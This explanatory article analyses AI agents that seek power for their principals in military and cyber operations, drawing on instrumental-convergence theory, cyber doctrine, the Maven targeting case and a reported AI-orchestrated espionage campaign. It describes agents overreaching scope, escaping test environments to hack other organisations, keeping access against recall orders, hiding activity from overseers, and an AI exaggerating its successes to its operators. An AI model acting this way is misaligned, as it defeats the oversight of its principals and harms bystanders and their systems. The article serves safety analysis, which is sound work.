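# Principal-directed power seeking in military, intelligence and cyber operations

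## Power seeking, principals and agents

In principal-directed power seeking, one party gains power for another at the other's request. Power here means the ability to achieve many different goals through control of resources, access or other actors. Soldiers do this when they take a bridge, and intelligence officers do it when they recruit a source inside a foreign ministry. States have begun to give some of this work to AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that plan and carry out the steps towards a goal given in words.

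Suppose a military command orders an AI agent to take control of an adversary's server. To follow the order, the agent has to gain access to the server, keep that access, and stop the defenders from removing it. Theories of AI risk treat these same behaviours as signs that an agent is escaping human control. Someone who saw the agent's actions but not the order could not easily tell whether it was obeying its commanders or escaping their control.

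Real programmes come close to this case. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports on documents describing ECHOTRIBBLE, a US Army Cyber Command project for agents that would move autonomously through an adversary's computer systems and "neutralize" targets there. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) describes an earlier espionage campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, which the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025. AI agents carried out an estimated 80–90% of the campaign's tactical operations against about 30 targets.

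### Instrumental convergence

The worry about agents and power goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm, because almost any goal gives a sufficiently advanced system reason to protect itself, guard its goal against changes and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and expected them in any such system "unless explicitly counteracted". The standard illustration is a chess robot, which has reason to acquire computing power and money for books and tutors because both would improve its play. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) extends this reasoning to breaking into computers and robbing banks. Breaking into a computer would be an alarming side effect of the chess robot's goal, whereas it is the server agent's assigned task.

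An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The claim that very different final goals make the same instrumental goals useful, including power, is usually called instrumental convergence, a name given by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources as such instrumental goals. The argument for survival is typical. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

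A modest goal does not necessarily remove the incentive to acquire resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent keeps acquiring resources if it gives up nothing to get them and has no better use for its time. Bostrom grants that further acquisition may not be worthwhile for agents that must give up a lot to get resources, or that compete with others of similar strength.

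The philosopher Joe Carlsmith turned these ideas into an explicit argument about catastrophe. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power over people would bring them.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
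3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, on the order of a trillion dollars in total.
5. Some of this power seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome would be an existential catastrophe.

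Carlsmith put the probability of the whole chain at about 5% in April 2021, and at more than 10% a year later. The third and fourth premises rely on instrumental convergence. Carlsmith argues that if a system plans strategically in pursuit of objectives its designers did not intend, it will by default have reason to seek power over people who might get in its way, since power helps with objectives almost by definition. Carlsmith presents this as an empirical claim that could be false. For instance, training might produce systems that never consider such plans.

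Critics dispute the inference that agents will seek power because it is useful to them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are often conflated: that power would help agents reach their goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank given the chance, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. Thorstad concludes that neither the informal arguments nor the best-known mathematical ones establish the third claim, which the catastrophe argument requires.

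Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that power is a convergent goal, and finds some truth in it. The paper models an agent moving through a decision tree, with final goals drawn at random because we do not know what it wants. But many options cannot be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals, so the idea often predicts little. It predicts more when the agent could gain absolute or near-absolute power.

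An agent that controls one server is far from absolute power, so Tarsney's result gives little reason to expect it to seek more. But the debate applies differently to an agent that has been ordered to acquire power. Thorstad's strongest point is that an agent may decline to pursue power it could use. In the server case, the agent has already been ordered to pursue power, but how much, from whom and for how long are still open.

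### When power is the task

People who find the general argument overblown often point out that most tasks are small. Carlsmith makes a version of this point about "myopic" objectives, which concern only the near future. Power takes time to gain and more time to use, so an agent that only has to book a flight this afternoon has weak reasons to hoard resources such as computing power, or to deceive anyone, for a later advantage.

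That reassurance depends on power being a diversion from the task. The booking agent would spend effort taking over extra machines without getting any closer to making the booking. But the server agent's task is to gain control, so any control it gains is immediate progress, and a short deadline gives it a reason to take control faster.

It is also unclear how much control would be enough for the server agent. The defenders want their machine back, so every additional form of control makes the agent's hold on it a little more secure. Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps acquiring resources to be more certain of success, while the server agent has an opponent. Carlsmith describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide and seek among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, but they learned to seize the ramps and lock them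 away. They had no direct use for the ramps, but seekers could use them to get over the hiders' walls. In a contest, then, an agent has reason to control whatever the other side might need, which may be a great deal. The environment was simple, as Carlsmith notes, and the researchers were not trying to discourage the agents from taking things.

Training is also a weaker safeguard here. Carlsmith expects that developers will ordinarily select against any power seeking they can observe. Whoever trains the server agent cannot always do that, because they want it to be good at seizing control in the right place. They have to reward power seeking in some situations and penalise it in others, and hope that the agent learns the difference.

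Carlsmith notes in a footnote that systems with perfectly good objectives will also have incentives to seek power, but that the objectives can themselves encode which kinds are acceptable. An order to hold one named server until Friday, by stated means, does this. It limits the agent to the targets, means and duration that the commander has authorised, which together make up the scope of the task. An agent that treats scope as part of its objective may be quite safe with such a task, but one that treats scope as an obstacle to controlling the server is dangerous even if the task lasts an hour.

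### Delegated power seeking, overreach and own power seeking

The terms "principal" and "agent" come from law and economics. A principal is a person or body that an agent acts for and takes instructions from. The agent may be an AI system or, in comparisons with human practice, a person or a military force. One agent can have several principals. Anthropic names three kinds for its Claude models: the company itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users.

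In delegated power seeking, an agent gains power that its principal asked it to gain and stays within the limits the principal set. The server agent does this when it takes the named machine, holds it until Friday and then gives it up. This is not misaligned in Carlsmith's sense, which applies only when designers did not intend the effort to gain or keep power and the effort stems from a problem with the system's objectives.

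Overreach is pursuing an assigned task by gaining power the principal did not authorise. The server agent overreaches if it also takes control of a neutral company's machines to secure its hold on the target. Instrumental convergence predicts overreach even when the agent's only final goal is the task, if it gives too little weight to the principal's limits. In the summer of 2026, as DefenseScoop reported, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations; one OpenAI model attacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face. Those agents overreached if they were still trying to complete their tests, but the problem is more serious if they were pursuing some other goal.

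Own power seeking is gaining or keeping power for ends other than the assigned task and the principal's wishes. For example, when Friday comes and the command no longer needs the server, the agent might quietly keep its access for some purpose of its own. Carlsmith mentions one possible cause, which is that the agent came to want power for its own sake because having power went along with high scores in training.

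Overreach can be hard to tell apart from an agent's own power seeking. An agent that ignores a recall order because it has not finished its task is keeping power against its principal's express wishes, and to an observer it looks like an agent pursuing its own ends. By the definitions above it is overreaching, since the assigned task still explains its behavior. The distinction matters in practice because clearer limits, or a task that counts obeying recall as part of success, might correct an overreaching agent but would do little to correct one with its own ends.

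The same act can also change category without any change in the agent. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, describes how Army Cyber Command trains agents in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), has people check and retrain them, and then lets them work on the Army's own network. The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said the command treats each agent like a human operator with basic permissions and reduces the guardrails over time. A step that is overreach one month may therefore be within scope the next. Classifying an agent's action requires the principal's orders as well as the agent's record.

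### Reinforcement learning and dispositions

Developers usually build a language-model agent by training a model to predict text, training it further on examples of good answers, and then applying reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt may take many steps, each consisting of an observation and an action.

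*Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) describes a simple case from a public competition in which entrants built a "blue" agent to defend a simulated network against a scripted "red" attacker. Every turn, the blue agent lost points for each machine on which the attacker held privileged access, and more points for more important machines, so its score effectively tracked how much of the network the attacker controlled.

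This kind of reward shapes what an agent does without specifying what it should want. Carlsmith borrows an example in which a system is trained to reach the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system may have learned to find exits or to find green arrows, and its scores will be the same either way until someone moves the arrow. Similarly, an agent that scores highly for seizing the right server may have learned simply to seize servers.

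A model has a disposition to act in some way if, given its present weights, it would tend to act that way across a range of circumstances, including ones that have not come up. Similarly, glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The term does not imply that the model has feelings or conscious wishes. Researchers can only sample a disposition, by putting the model in many situations and counting how often it acts that way.

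Such counts can change a lot during training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the same 76 test scenarios to 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model. The scenarios covered behaviours such as evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying and deception, and a second AI model judged whether each answer showed the reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts. The share of answers that did was 25% after training on example answers, rose to 46% early in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and fell to 12% in the final version. A test of a single version could therefore have supported either an alarming conclusion or a comforting one. The fall is better established than the height of the peak, because two judge models agreed on only 55% of the answers at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues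 also point out that such answers do not show that the model holds a corresponding goal, or that it would behave the same way elsewhere.

The same caution applies to good answers. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine itself a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked if it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as evidence that language models do not interpret their goals as literally as the machines in the classic thought experiments. That seems right about understanding, but Carlsmith had already argued that understanding what people want is easier than getting a system to pursue it. A refusal in conversation is only weak evidence of how an agent would behave hours into an operation, while a defender is trying to remove it.

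The disposition that matters most for the server agent is an acquisitive one, a learned tendency to gain or keep power when the task does not call for it. Two agents could perform equally well on every server operation and always stay within scope, even if only one had this tendency. The difference might appear only when they were given other work, such as tidying a company's files, and one of them collected access rights it did not need. This is an example of carry-over, in which behaviour learned in one kind of task appears in other kinds.

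A command that wants such agents therefore has to ask whether an agent's behaviour and the orders it received are enough to show if it is seeking power as instructed, overreaching, or pursuing its own goals. It also has to ask whether training an agent to seek power on request makes it more likely to do so without being asked.

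## What military, intelligence and cyber tasks ask an agent to gain

How much power an agent has to hold depends on the purpose of its operation. If a commander wants an adversary's server wrecked, the agent needs to control it only until the damage is done, whereas reading the server's traffic for a year requires the agent to keep its access undetected for the whole year.

### Denying, seizing and spying

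US military doctrine has precise terms for most of these purposes, set out in Joint Publication 3-12, the armed forces' manual on cyberspace operations. The definitions below come from *JP 3-12* of June 2018, the latest public edition. The Pentagon revised the manual in December 2022, but only people with a Defense Department access card can read the new text, according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites the newer manual for a general definition of cyberspace operations that matches the 2018 wording, but the more specific definitions below may have changed.

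A cyber attack usually aims to deny the adversary some function, to a specified level and for a specified time. *JP 3-12* distinguishes three forms of denial. Degrading a target removes a stated percentage of its capacity. Disrupting it removes all of its capacity for a period, normally with a set start and stop. Destroying it removes the function completely and beyond repair, although planners judge this over the span of the conflict, because an adversary with enough time and resources can rebuild many targets. Attackers can also manipulate a target by controlling or changing the adversary's information or systems so that something fails in the physical world. The network may seem to work normally until that failure.

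The manual puts spying under "exploitation", along with gaining and maintaining access to networks of military value and getting into position for later operations. Its list of attacks has no separate entry for seizure. The closest match is a passage on manoeuvre, which includes controlling "key terrain" in a network where necessary. In the table below, seizing a resource means taking it to use it, as soldiers take a bridge.

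| Purpose | What the adversary loses | What the principal gains | What the agent must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrade | A set share of a function's capacity | A slower or weaker opponent for a time | Enough access to keep the function at the set level |
| Disrupt | The whole function for a set period | Freedom to act during that period | Access until the stop time, or the means to cause an outage of that length |
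| Destroy | The function, for at least the length of the conflict | Freedom from whatever the function did, but no new resource | Access or a weapon until the target is gone, and nothing afterwards |
| Manipulate | Reliable information or control, often without knowing it | Use of the adversary's own systems against the adversary | Hidden control for as long as the deception lasts |
| Seize | The resource | The resource | Control, against attempts to retake it, until the handover |
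| Collect intelligence | Secrecy, but not the resource | Knowledge, and often a position for later operations | Hidden access for as long as the principal wants information |

Destruction leaves an agent with the least access or control. A missile can hit a target without gaining access to it, and an agent that destroys a machine it has broken into loses its access to that machine. Seizure and spying succeed only while the agent keeps control of what it has seized or access to what it is spying on.

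The contrast is weaker in the run-up to an attack. An intruder usually has to get inside a network before destroying anything there, and *JP 3-12* notes that access can disappear at any time if someone changes how the systems are set up. An agent that has to be ready to destroy a network may therefore need to gain access months in advance and hold it until the attack, which gives it a reason to keep a spare way in.

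The tasks also differ in how an agent could know that it has finished. The definitions of degrading and disrupting include a level or a time. Exploitation serves "current and future operations", which have no natural end, so the order must set one. The manual requires a coordinated order for every offensive mission, with careful consideration of scope, rules of engagement and measurable objectives. But the tasks that make an agent hold power longest have definitions that offer the least guidance on when to give it up.

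The scope of an operation may also extend beyond the adversary's own machines, since exploitation can include gaining access to intermediary systems on the way to a target. An agent that takes over a third party's computer may therefore be exceeding its orders or acting within them.

The manual classifies missions as offensive or defensive by the intent of whoever ordered them, regardless of the actions, forces or tools used. American planners often do not know the intent behind foreign intrusions, so they use the catch-all term "malicious cyberspace activity" for them.

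### Intruders' tactics and convergent goals

MITRE's ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' behaviour, gives a more detailed list of what intruders try to gain. It groups actions by tactic, meaning the immediate reason for an action, such as getting passwords. The October 2026 version has 15 tactics for organisations' networks and covers 182 groups of intruders, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Several of the tactics look very much like the goals in theories of instrumental convergence.

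The closest match is Resource Development, in which intruders establish resources to support their operations. This is the resource acquisition that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, with an intrusion as the goal. Credential Access and Privilege Escalation also match well because they increase an intruder's power. Someone with more passwords and higher permissions can read, change or delete more of what is on a network. Most of that power is limited to the network, though, so full control of a shipping company's network is of little use for curing a disease or winning at chess.

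The resemblance between persistence and the survival goal is mostly superficial. CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, describes persistence as keeping access to systems across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. That access can outlast the agent, since the principal could switch the agent off overnight and give the same access to a different agent or a person in the morning. The two goals coincide only when the agent runs on the machines it has taken, because then losing access means being shut down.

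Two other tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment, concern hiding from defenders and breaking their security tools. MITRE created them by splitting an older category, according to the April edition of its *Updates* (2026). Theorists worry about an agent that hides from its own principal. ATT&CK has no category for that because it describes intruders from the network owner's point of view. However, the skills may be nearly identical, since an agent that can keep its activity out of a defender's logs has learned much of what it would need to keep that activity out of its commander's logs.

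Bostrom expected agents to resist changes to their final goals. ATT&CK has no counterpart to this convergent goal, because a network's defenders want to remove an intruder and have no particular interest in changing its goals. Resistance to such changes matters a great deal to principals who need to correct or retrain an agent, but ATT&CK doesn't help them detect it. Collection, Exfiltration and Impact usually have no convergent counterpart either, since stealing or damaging data is often the intruder's purpose.

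MITRE's catalogue gives some support to instrumental convergence. Spies, extortionists and political activists have different goals but go through many of the same stages when they break into a network. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found that suspected state groups, criminals and lone individuals organised AI agents in the same way. But all of these people had already decided to break in, and MITRE designed its categories to fit intrusions in general. The overlap therefore shows that access and permissions are useful to intruders with very different aims, but not that an agent with an ordinary office task would become an intruder.

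### Maven in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the Pentagon, helps US commanders choose targets. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026), it uses Claude and other AI tools to propose targets, rank them by strategic importance and help match weapons to them. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that US forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within about a month.

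In these accounts, Maven influences which targets officers look at and in what order, but it holds almost nothing belonging to the adversary. It doesn't need to occupy Iranian networks, and other people and machines carry out the strikes. Its influence is modest if officers examine each recommendation, but large if they accept nearly all of them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that the company's principle is that "a human makes the final decision", and said he thought the military had obeyed it. He also said Anthropic does not know exactly how the military used its models. The Next Web points out that these statements are hard to reconcile. A company that cannot see how a customer uses its model is poorly placed to confirm that the customer kept to its terms.

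The first day's pace averaged about one target every 86 seconds. This figure doesn't measure how long each target was reviewed, since many people can review targets at once and planners may have prepared some of them before the war. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that a target is legitimate. Critics made a similar complaint at a Washington hearing in September, as reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The tools are also getting faster. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reported on one in June.

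The best-known failure came on the first day, when a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed about 156 civilians, 120 of them children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven recommended it for attack, and some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

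Nothing in that account suggests that Maven was seeking power for itself. An old error passed through a fast process, and no human caught it when making the final decision. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than whether anyone checks the result afterwards. This is persuasive for mistakes but less so for an agent that holds power, because by the time anyone checks, it may be too late to take the power back.

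### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a state-sponsored group used Claude to seek intelligence from technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of its roughly 30 targets. To collect any intelligence, Claude had to gain access to a victim's systems, widen that access and stay long enough to find what was valuable.

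People chose the targets and approved the most consequential steps, including moving from scouting a target to breaking in, using stolen credentials to go further, and making the final choice of data to take. Their involvement was brief. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude worked on a victim's database for two to six hours, and a person then reviewed the results for five to twenty minutes.

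The agent could gain a good deal of power between approvals. In the database example, Anthropic lists setting up lasting access among the things Claude did autonomously, while the human reviewed the findings and approved which data to take. The access was already in place by the time of that approval. This still looks like delegated power seeking, since lasting access served the group's purposes. The group apparently passed its access on to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted.

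The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, so Claude was misled about who was giving it instructions and why. Claude also exaggerated its successes, sometimes reporting credentials that did not work, and the operators had to check its results. An agent can therefore overstate what it controls even when it has no evident reason to mislead anyone.

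People controlled the decisive steps in both operations, but the AI was left with very different amounts of power, so human approval of the final step is not enough to distinguish them. By Anthropic's account of its principle, a human has the final say when Maven recommends a target, and Maven has no power in Iran after the strike. The espionage group approved whole stages of work, and Claude held access to other people's systems for hours during those stages.

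### How far agents act without approval in late 2026

The espionage group's way of working has since become common among the attackers that Anthropic catches. In its review of cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic reports that people set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole, while agents did much of the work in between. In one operation, which the company links to Russian espionage, people stepped in mainly to refine the agents' workflows. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and has records only of its own models, so the review is better evidence of what attackers can do than of how often they do it.

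The US Army describes a more cautious approach. According to TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces*, Army Cyber Command trains each agent for a specific job, such as analyst or developer, and the agent must qualify before it goes on missions under human supervision. In DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, Eubank, the command's head, said that humans were responsible for all risk and that the command had not "turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf". Human responsibility for risk, as the Army defines it, need not mean that a person approves every step.

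The command does not treat this as a permanent limit. In a spring exercise with technology companies, officials discussed which defensive processes they could eventually automate completely. "It's not just about augmenting the human," Eubank told reporters, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). The main lesson, he told Breaking Defense and other outlets, was that the command had to decide how much risk to accept from agents. DefenseScoop reported that the Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, has spoken of agents that respond to intruders with a human operator "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously". By October, Eubank was saying that the command constantly refines its human oversight, according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026).

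Some drones already have to operate without human guidance when jamming cuts the link to their operators, according to Amir Husain, co-author of a book on AI and warfare, cited in Fortune (2026). Such a drone may have to finish its attack alone, but it does not have to keep control of anything afterwards. The Pentagon wants many more unmanned systems. It plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command initially operational by 1 October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo's mission statement covers building such systems cheaply and at scale, but does not cover which decisions they may make alone.

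The Army's ECHOTRIBBLE project would bring this kind of independence to offensive cyber operations. Biddle found that a question-and-answer document for contractors explains that "neutralizing" a target could mean disabling it temporarily or completely, or deleting it. These correspond to disruption and destruction in the 2018 doctrine, the purposes that can leave an agent with little or nothing at the end. But an agent that has to find its own way to the target must gain and hold access to other systems along the way. In October the Army picked a bid for the project, and Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, quoted an expert who was worried about this part of the task: "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?"

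## Measuring whose power an operation increases

A log of the systems an agent entered on its way to a target does not show how much power the agent gained, or how much of that power went to its principal. To determine this, an observer needs a measure that applies equally to the adversary, the principal and the agent. The best-known one comes from reinforcement learning theory.

### Power as average success across goals

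Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure power by how well an agent could do, on average, if chance picked its goal. The name of the measure is in capitals to distinguish it from the ordinary word:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

- s is the agent's present state, meaning everything about its situation that affects what can happen next.
- R is a reward function, which gives every state a number and so stands for a goal. R(s) is the reward for the present state.
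- γ (gamma) is the discount rate, between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, so an agent with γ near 1 cares about the distant future and one with γ near 0 hardly looks ahead.
- V*(s) is the largest discounted total of reward that the agent can expect from s onwards if it acts perfectly. It depends on both R and γ.
- E is the average over a distribution of reward functions, which whoever uses the measure has to choose.

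Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't control. The factor (1−γ)/γ turns a total over an endless future into an average per step. Without it, scores would grow without limit as agents became more patient.

Suppose that the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent permanently in a shutdown state gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can either stay put or move permanently to one other state gets the higher of the two states' rewards, which averages 2/3. Shutdown has positive POWER because some of the randomly chosen goals favour being shut down. Differences in POWER are therefore more informative than its absolute values.

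### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues proved that if one state offers a copy of every option available at another, and perhaps more, it has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. "Most" here means that when the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles support the claim as contradict it. Under some further conditions, an action that keeps more options open is also optimal for most reward functions.

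Another theorem applies to agents that maximise only their average reward over an endless future. If such an agent can reach several states where it could stay for ever, it tends not to end up in any particular one of them. Being shut down is usually such a state, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

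These results concern optimal policies in worlds with a finite number of states. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that does at least as well as any other. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in many real tasks the agent sees only part of the situation. They expect the main conclusions to carry over to trained agents but have not proved it. They also did not yet understand when POWER seeking takes power away from others, which is what a military operation is meant to do.

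The action that leads to more POWER is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one path leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first path is optimal for only a third of goals. This can happen because POWER is an average over goals, so a state that is much better for a few goals can have more POWER even if it is slightly worse for the rest.

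Turner has since become more doubtful about the link between the theorems and trained systems. In a note on a post by Stavrianos, whom Turner mentored, Turner calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an AI system's goals. The theorems describe an agent that perfectly pursues a randomly chosen goal, so they cannot establish what the server agent learned from being rewarded for seizing servers.

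The formula also assumes perfect play. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have a reader buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say the reader has the power to win the lottery. They offer a variant that replaces perfect play with the best policy the agent knows. Under that variant, an agent that learns a better way to pursue its goals gains power even if the outside world has not changed.

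### Power among several actors

The original formula treats everyone else as part of the scenery. Stavrianos and Turner extended it to games in which several players each have their own goals. Each player privately receives a "type", which determines what it wants, and then all of them choose actions at once. A player's POWER is the best reward it could expect from its own choice of action, averaged over its possible types, while everyone else's strategy stays fixed:

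POWER(i, σ) = E[max f(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)]

Here i is the player, σ is the full set of strategies and σ₋ᵢ the strategies of everyone except i. The function f gives the reward that player i expects if its type is t and it takes action a. The maximum is taken over i's actions and the average over i's types. A player's POWER therefore depends heavily on how the other players behave. On a team project, for example, you have a lot of POWER if your colleagues do everything you ask and very little if they sabotage you.

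Stavrianos proves that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, the players' POWER adds up to at least c. The sum is exactly c if and only if the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

Chess shows why the total can exceed c. If the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, c is 0. In a game between two beginners, either could win by playing perfectly while the other kept making mistakes, so each has a POWER close to 1 and the total is close to 2. As the players improve, they make fewer mistakes and the total falls towards 0. Similarly, a badly defended server adds to the power of both its owner and anyone able to break in.

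The theorem guarantees that one side's gain equals the other's loss, but only when the players are already making their best replies and their rewards have a constant sum. Wars often fail the second condition because they leave both sides worse off. A follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, proposes more generally that power becomes scarcer as players' aims diverge, but only as a hypothesis. The definition covers only a single round of simultaneous choices. Any real operation involves a sequence of moves, which Stavrianos left for later work.

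### Ten machines and three actors

Suppose an adversary controls ten machines, each serving a different one of ten equally likely goals. Let an actor's power be the share of those goals it can reach with the machines it controls. The adversary starts at 1.0, and the principal and its agent each start at 0.

This share is a special case of POWER. Suppose that controlling a machine earns the actor a reward of 1 at every future step if it has the matching goal, and nothing if it has any other goal. The discounted future rewards for a goal within reach add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1−γ). Multiplying by (1−γ)/γ gives 1 for each goal within reach and 0 for each of the others, so the average over the ten goals is the share within reach.

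The principal orders an operation against four of the machines. It could end in three ways:

| Outcome | Adversary | Principal | Agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent disables four machines | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| The agent seizes four and hands them over | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| The agent seizes four for the principal and keeps working access | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The adversary loses 0.4 in all three outcomes, so a score based on its loss would rate them the same. An agent trained on that score would have no reason to prefer a clean handover to keeping access for itself. Adding the principal's gain to the score separates disabling from seizing, but a clean handover and retained access still score the same because they differ only in the agent's column.

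The total can be 1.4 even though there are only ten machines, because the principal and the agent can both use the same four as long as neither gets in the other's way. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by asking. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza, but only because the others would give way.

The principal's 0.4 in the last row is of this kind if the agent can lock the principal out. If the agent stops cooperating, the principal's power falls to 0, even though nothing else on the network has changed. The multi-agent formula holds the agent's strategy fixed when calculating the principal's POWER, so whoever does the calculation must already have assumed how the agent would respond to an unwelcome order. If the principal can cancel the agent's access at any moment, the agent keeps its 0.4 only as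 long as the principal allows. Each figure is therefore worth calculating twice, once with the other party cooperating and once with it refusing.

The example simplifies by counting only control that an actor already has, whereas V* looks ahead to everything the actor could achieve. An agent certain to capture four machines tomorrow has nearly as much POWER today as it will have afterwards. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that in the extreme case, where every state can lead to every other and the agent does not discount the future at all, its POWER is the same in every state. Turner and colleagues also show that if an agent can move between two states in a single step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1−γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. When γ is close to 1, the measure would therefore hardly change after the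 capture of a server that could easily change hands again. For an operation lasting days, it makes more sense to choose a lower γ or to count present control directly.

### Bystanders

The table has no column for anyone outside the conflict, such as a neutral company whose machines lie on the way to the target. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to such bystanders when an AI assistant serves somebody else. It measures empowerment, which is how much an actor's choices affect what happens next. This is a different quantity from POWER. Formally, empowerment is the mutual information between the actor's actions and the later state of the world. If a bystander ends up in the same place whatever it does, its empowerment is zero.

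The experiments took place on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander walked towards their own goals, while an assistant learned to help the user. One version of the assistant tried to maximise the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and another inferred the user's goal and worked towards it. Neither was trained to take the bystander into account. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability, then counted how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

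| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box at any time | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The bystander lost influence in different ways. Some assistants occupied its goal. One left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it would not have helped the user. The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user, at least when the assistant was pursuing an inferred goal. The version trained to empower the user had less reason to do this because its calculations assumed that the bystander would move at random.

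Yang and colleagues also proved that the bystander loses empowerment overall if the assistant often enough chooses actions that help the user at the bystander's expense, and the resulting losses outweigh any gains elsewhere. This proof does little more than add up gains and losses, and the contrast between the two columns is more informative. The same abilities led to very different results depending on the assistant's goal, so an agent's capabilities are a poor guide to how much power it will take from others.

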